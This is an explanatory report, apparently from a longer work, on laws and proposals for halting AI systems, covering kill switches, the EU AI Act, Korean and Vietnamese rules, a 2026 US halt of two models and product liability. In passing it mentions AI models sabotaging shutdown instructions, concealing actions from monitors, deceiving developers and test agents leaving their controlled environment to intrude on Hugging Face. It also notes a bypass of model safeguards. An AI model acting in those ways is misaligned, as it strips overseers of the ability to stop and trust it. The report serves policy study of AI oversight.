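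### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Financial regulators required kill switches before AI legislators did. Since January 2018, the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they are connected to. A firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Compliance staff need either direct access to the kill function or direct contact at all times with someone who has it. The firm's monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

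A parallel regulation requires trading venues to have their own kill function. A venue can use it when a firm is technically unable to delete its own orders, or after a regulator has suspended the firm. The firm and the venue can therefore each halt the same orders through separately controlled kill functions.

The EU rule requires the switch to cancel in-flight actions, meaning orders already sent but not yet executed. A firm that shut down its trading program but left its orders at the exchange would not comply. Because the firm has to know where each order came from, it can also stop one faulty algorithm and leave the others running. The switch is meant as an emergency measure, but the regulation doesn't define an emergency, so the firm has to choose its own trigger.

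The American counterpart is Rule 15c3-5, the market-access rule that the SEC enforced against Knight Capital. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake, but it doesn't mention a kill switch. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Like the payment agent's gateway, they check each order before it leaves.

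Both rules apply whether or not the algorithm contains an AI model. They are practical partly because orders have a standard form and reach the market through a limited number of venues. The actions of an agent that sends emails, edits files and makes payments have no comparable standard form or limited set of channels, so a legislator could not simply copy the trading rules.

### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

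The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or act as safety components in critical infrastructure. An agent that pays a company's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. This is often the company that built the application rather than the one that trained the model. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system on a rented model and uses it is therefore both provider and deployer.

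Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The instructions for use must describe the oversight measures. Perez points out that the Act gives no public authority any power over the button.

Article 26(5) requires a deployer to monitor the system and to suspend its use if there is reason to think the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. Perez objects that the provider writes those instructions and that the deployer has no independent way to find the risks because it can't inspect the model. This objection is strongest for faults inside the model. A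 deployer can find many other faults by checking the system's results, as the retailer did with its refunds.

Public authorities also have powers, mostly over products on the market. A national authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and the company has at most 15 working days to comply. The order can apply to a system that is already running, because the Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system. But since compliance can take up to three weeks, the power suits a product with a lasting defect better than an agent that is misbehaving now.

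Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require providers of general-purpose models, which many different applications use, to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice commit to taking the same steps themselves if they judge a model's risks unacceptable.

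### Reporting an incident without spoiling the evidence

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority. Serious incidents include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if critical infrastructure is affected. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

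The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under this rule, the provider may still halt the system, but an engineer could not overwrite a faulty configuration at 14:20 and mention it only in a report two weeks later. Providers and deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, much longer than Anthropic's 30-day default in 2025.

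These provisions don't amount to a procedure for halting a system. Perez observes that the Act specifies the order in which companies inform one another but not the order in which they act, and that it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, including the built-in stop and the duty to suspend. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Incident reporting concerns the same high-risk systems, so in practice it probably follows the same timetable.

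### Korea, Vietnam and a count of forty instruments

South Korea's government can order an emergency shutdown, a power the EU lacks, but companies have no duty to build a shutdown function. Under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies install a shutdown function, so an agency could order a shutdown that nobody can carry out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across government, with no institution dedicated to using it, would work in an emergency.

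Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds only a power for the minister to order a company to end a violation after a finding that it has breached its safety duties. The law also funds research into how to implement the emergency shutdown from the older law.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, comes closest to combining a duty on companies to act with a state power to intervene. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, without first showing that the company failed to act. Perez considers this the most complete national assignment of responsibility for stopping AI systems, although it applies only after a serious incident. For systems already running when the law took effect, the state can request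 a suspension if it finds that they pose a risk of serious harm.

Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies, and found binding requirements to stop in only seven: the AI Act, the two Korean laws, the Vietnamese law, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the AI Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or someone's right to use it. In California, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI-made content, but other customers' copies keep running.

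The count depends on Perez's selection, which excludes laws about activities that existed before AI. It therefore omits the European trading regulation, even though that regulation contains a more precise kill function than any of the seven. A company should also check its own industry's rules before concluding that no stop requirement applies.

Three leading AI companies' own policies don't require them to build a means of stopping a model already in use. Perez found that Anthropic's policy provides for delaying development, Google DeepMind's for withholding a release, and OpenAI's for halting development once a model reaches a critical level of capability.

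### How the US government stopped two models in June 2026

The American government has already forced an AI product off the market without a law written for the purpose. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that sent requests about cyber-security, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

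The Commerce Department's directive of June 12 was an export control, a rule about who may receive sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

The government never published the directive. It pointed to a demonstrated way of bypassing the safeguards, but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

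The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, access resumed on June 30, and Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after 19 days, with a filter against the bypass. According to Perez, current laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged, conditional reopening. No law set the conditions in this case, so the next company could not rely on being treated the same way.

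OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request, under protest. The request rested on voluntary agreements. An executive order signed a week before the June directive had set up cooperation with developers, but the relevant section states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 recommends controls and audits but has no provision for halting a system.

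American state laws mainly require reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the recipient of a report the power to interrupt the model.

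### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to build kill switches and give powers to the government. It would cover a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A business that runs a payment agent only for itself would not be covered, but the provider of its model might be.

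Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could then order a proportionate response. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the company would carry out the order on its own servers, so there would be no button in a government building.

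The scope of the power depends on what counts as a covered incident. One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others require no harm, and include sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, concealing actions from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Read literally, the last would cover a chatbot that promotes the wrong brand of shoes, so the limit on the power in minor cases would come largely from the requirement that the response be proportionate.

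Under the bill's text, the secretary could order a stop only after an incident has occurred. A credible risk matters only when the department decides which capabilities companies must maintain. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as one over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which suggests that a danger would be enough.

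After an order, the bill would require the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would then have five days to decide, and if it did not respond, the request would count as refused. A company that filed at the deadline could therefore wait until seven days after the order for an answer, unless a federal appeals court intervened first. The bill sets no conditions for a restart.

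Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue from a system that earns the qualifying minimum of $500 million a year, and about 15 per cent of the daily revenue from one that earns $50 billion.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", while OpenAI's agents were taking a test and one of the models was unreleased. A lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The sponsor's copy has a drafting date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face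 disclosed the intrusion, which may explain the poor fit.

As of November 26, 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the developer decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on September 16 to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, which ended the attempt without a vote on the bill. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks,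 which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

The FRONTIER Act, which two House members from different parties introduced in July, concerns AI development more than systems already in use. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike Lieu's bill, the act would not require an incident first. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing some new duties on AI developers. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better, but she had not published the new text by late November.

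California came closest to legally requiring developers to build a kill switch. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under their control. They would also have had to state in advance when they would use it and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. The same objection applies to the House bill, which also selects systems by the cost of computing power.

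The table compares the main laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Duty to build a switch | Duty to use it | Public power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading regulation | Yes, for the firm's unexecuted orders | No defined trigger | Separate rules let regulators suspend a firm |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for a deployer that has reason to see a risk | Withdrawal or recall, but no power over the stop button |
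| AI Act, general-purpose models | No | Only under the voluntary code | The Commission can require withdrawal or recall |
| Korea, older law | Recommendation only | On request, unless there is good cause to refuse | Any central agency, for imminent harm to people |
| Vietnam | Not stated separately | After a serious incident | State agencies, after a serious incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Yes | On an official order | Homeland Security, after a covered incident |
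| AI Emergency Button Act (fast passage blocked) | Yes | The developer decides | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Under conditions the developer states in advance | No |

### Should a government hold the power?

A company bears the cost of halting its own product unnecessarily, but other people may bear much of the harm if it waits. This difference in incentives is the most general reason to give a public authority the power to order a halt. Missing authority was the most common gap in Perez's incident study, which adds some evidence for such a power, though not for agents or physical harm.

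Another reason is that in June 2026 the government was prepared to stop a model without a dedicated statute, so the practical choice may be whether that power comes with a procedure. Under the House bill, officials would have had to make a formal finding, report to Congress and defend the order in court. The directive gave Anthropic none of these protections. But the bill wouldn't repeal export controls, and an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient might keep using them.

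The cost of a false halt grows with the number of people who depend on the model. Halting the retailer's refund agent cost 1,500 euros. If 200,000 businesses with similar costs relied on the same model, stopping it for all of them would cost 300 million euros. If officials put the chance of a serious fault at 10 per cent, the halting rule would require them to expect at least 3 billion euros of harm to justify that order, but only 15,000 euros to justify suspending one business's account. This is a strong argument for narrow orders, which the bill allows. The bill requires the department to consider disruption of critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but not specifically when it issues an emergency order.

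A government might also misuse the power, for instance to punish a company that had criticised it. Requiring an incident first gives some protection, but the category of unintended goals is broad enough to weaken that protection. Outsiders would struggle to check the grounds for an order because the bill exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

Criminals might also exploit the switch. Marlin, a critic quoted in Computer Weekly, calls a shutdown button at every major AI company "a prize for anyone who wants to steal it", forge an order or demand a ransom. Leaving the controls with the companies avoids having one button that stops everything, but each company would still need to recognise a genuine order within minutes, and the bill does not set out how to do this.

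Marlin also objects that criminals can run open or foreign copies that no American order can reach. The bill covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or a similar channel. If someone downloads a model's weights and runs them at home, the developer can't switch the model off. This limits the power but doesn't make it useless, because in the July intrusion the agents were running on their developer's own systems.

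Stopping one model may not stop the agent that uses it. In the USA TODAY report *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares a model to an actor with an understudy. If the connection to OpenAI fails, the agent's harness can switch to Anthropic, then to another American company, and then to a Chinese model. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee a stop. This holds for an agent with copies in many places and accounts at many providers, but most businesses' agents have neither. An operator can also revoke an agent's access to a bank account or email, whichever model the agent uses. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says in the same report that a stop can be "trivially easy" at the level of one building.

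DW notes that the House bill, if passed, would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Daily fines and inspections would make refusal expensive. They would not help if a company wanted to comply but had lost control of the system, which is one of the situations the bill is meant for.

### Who compensates the person harmed

An order can stop further harm but doesn't compensate people already harmed. The AI Act mainly creates duties towards regulators, and its fines don't go to the injured. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI, so each country's law still governs negligence claims. However, the EU has rewritten its rules on defective products in Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

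The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. An injured person has to prove that she suffered damage, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider how the product behaves with other products and what it may learn after its sale.

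Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not for purely financial loss. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used even partly for them.

A component can be intangible, so a model that an application uses over the internet probably counts as one, though courts have not decided this yet. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the makers of both are liable. The component maker can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the product's design or from instructions given by the product's maker.

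Few customers could prove what happened inside such a system, so the directive makes this easier. If the claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, she need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

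This gives operators and providers a financial reason to preserve evidence. A company that erases its logs may have to disprove a defect without them. If a defect came from a later software update under the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that the product was sound when sold.

If two companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the whole amount from either. The one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. No contract between the companies can limit what the claimant recovers. A special rule allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree in advance not to reclaim the money from that company.

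### How the AI Act and contracts divide the work

For high-risk systems, the AI Act makes the provider responsible for design, documentation and incident reporting. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also ensure the data are relevant to the system's purpose. A breach may be evidence of carelessness, and breaking a safety rule can trigger the presumption of a defect, but a breach doesn't automatically make either company liable.

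Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, changes it substantially or changes its purpose. The original provider then loses that status for the system, but must still supply information and reasonable technical access. Perez warns that this can move the duty to act to the company less able to stop the system.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Perez notes that the Act does not cover what they owe each other when someone has to stop the system. The operator therefore has to use its contract to secure emergency help, access to a failed version and notice of model changes. Commercial software contracts also commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous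 year.

In the United States, compensation depends mostly on state law and contracts. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute which of them was responsible.

### One shared fault under these rules

The currency fault in the payment agent shows how little of this law protects a business. The new model sometimes left out the currency, and the new application assumed dollars. Suppose the wrong payments cost the company $100,000. The agent probably isn't high-risk, so the AI Act's rules on stopping and reporting don't apply to it. The company can't use the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only natural persons and doesn't cover purely financial loss. It would have to rely on its contract with the model provider.

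In the replays, the model accounted for 8 points of the 17-point rise in failures and the application for 9. A court need not adopt that split, because measuring a cause is different from assigning responsibility. If it did, the provider's share would be about $47,000. But if the contract capped the provider's liability at the $6,000 the company had paid in fees, the company would recover $6,000 and bear the other $94,000.

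The same kind of fault has a different legal result if it harms a consumer. Suppose a company in the EU sells an assistant that controls home heating. A family leaves for a week in January and tells it to keep the house at 15 degrees Celsius. The new model omits the unit from its order, and the new application assumes Fahrenheit instead of rejecting the order. Fifteen degrees Fahrenheit is about minus 9 Celsius, so the heating never comes on, the pipes burst, and the water does 20,000 euros of damage.

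The owner can sue the heating company as the maker of the product, even if she doesn't know about the missing unit. Her recorded request and the temperature in the house should make the claim plausible, and a court might treat a heating system that lets a house freeze as an obvious malfunction. If the heating company deletes the order log while repairing the fault, its failure to produce the log gives the court another reason to presume a defect.

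She could also sue the model provider, but that claim is harder to win. The provider would argue that an order without a unit is harmless in a properly designed application, so the defect came from the heating company's design. The heating company might answer that the old model always stated the unit and that nobody had announced a change. The replays would show that the failure needed both changes, but they wouldn't settle whether the model was unsafe by the directive's standard.

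Suppose the court finds both companies liable, uses the same 8-to-9 split, and upholds a clause that caps what the heating company can recover from the model provider at 3,000 euros. If the owner collects the 20,000 euros from the heating company, that company recovers 3,000 from the provider and bears 17,000. If she collects from the provider instead, the cap doesn't limit her claim. The provider then reclaims about 10,600 from the heating company and bears about 9,400. Her choice of defendant would therefore shift about 6,400 euros from one company to the other, although the fault is the same. A clause requiring the heating company to reimburse the provider for customers' claims would change the split again, if national law allowed it.

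If a similar system were a safety component in a city's heating network, it would probably be high-risk. Once the postponed duties apply, the provider would have to build in a way to stop it, and the operator would have to suspend the system if it saw a risk. After a serious and irreversible disruption, the provider would have two days to report it. The provider's engineers could stop the system at once, but if changing how it handled a missing unit could affect a later investigation, they would have to inform the authorities first.
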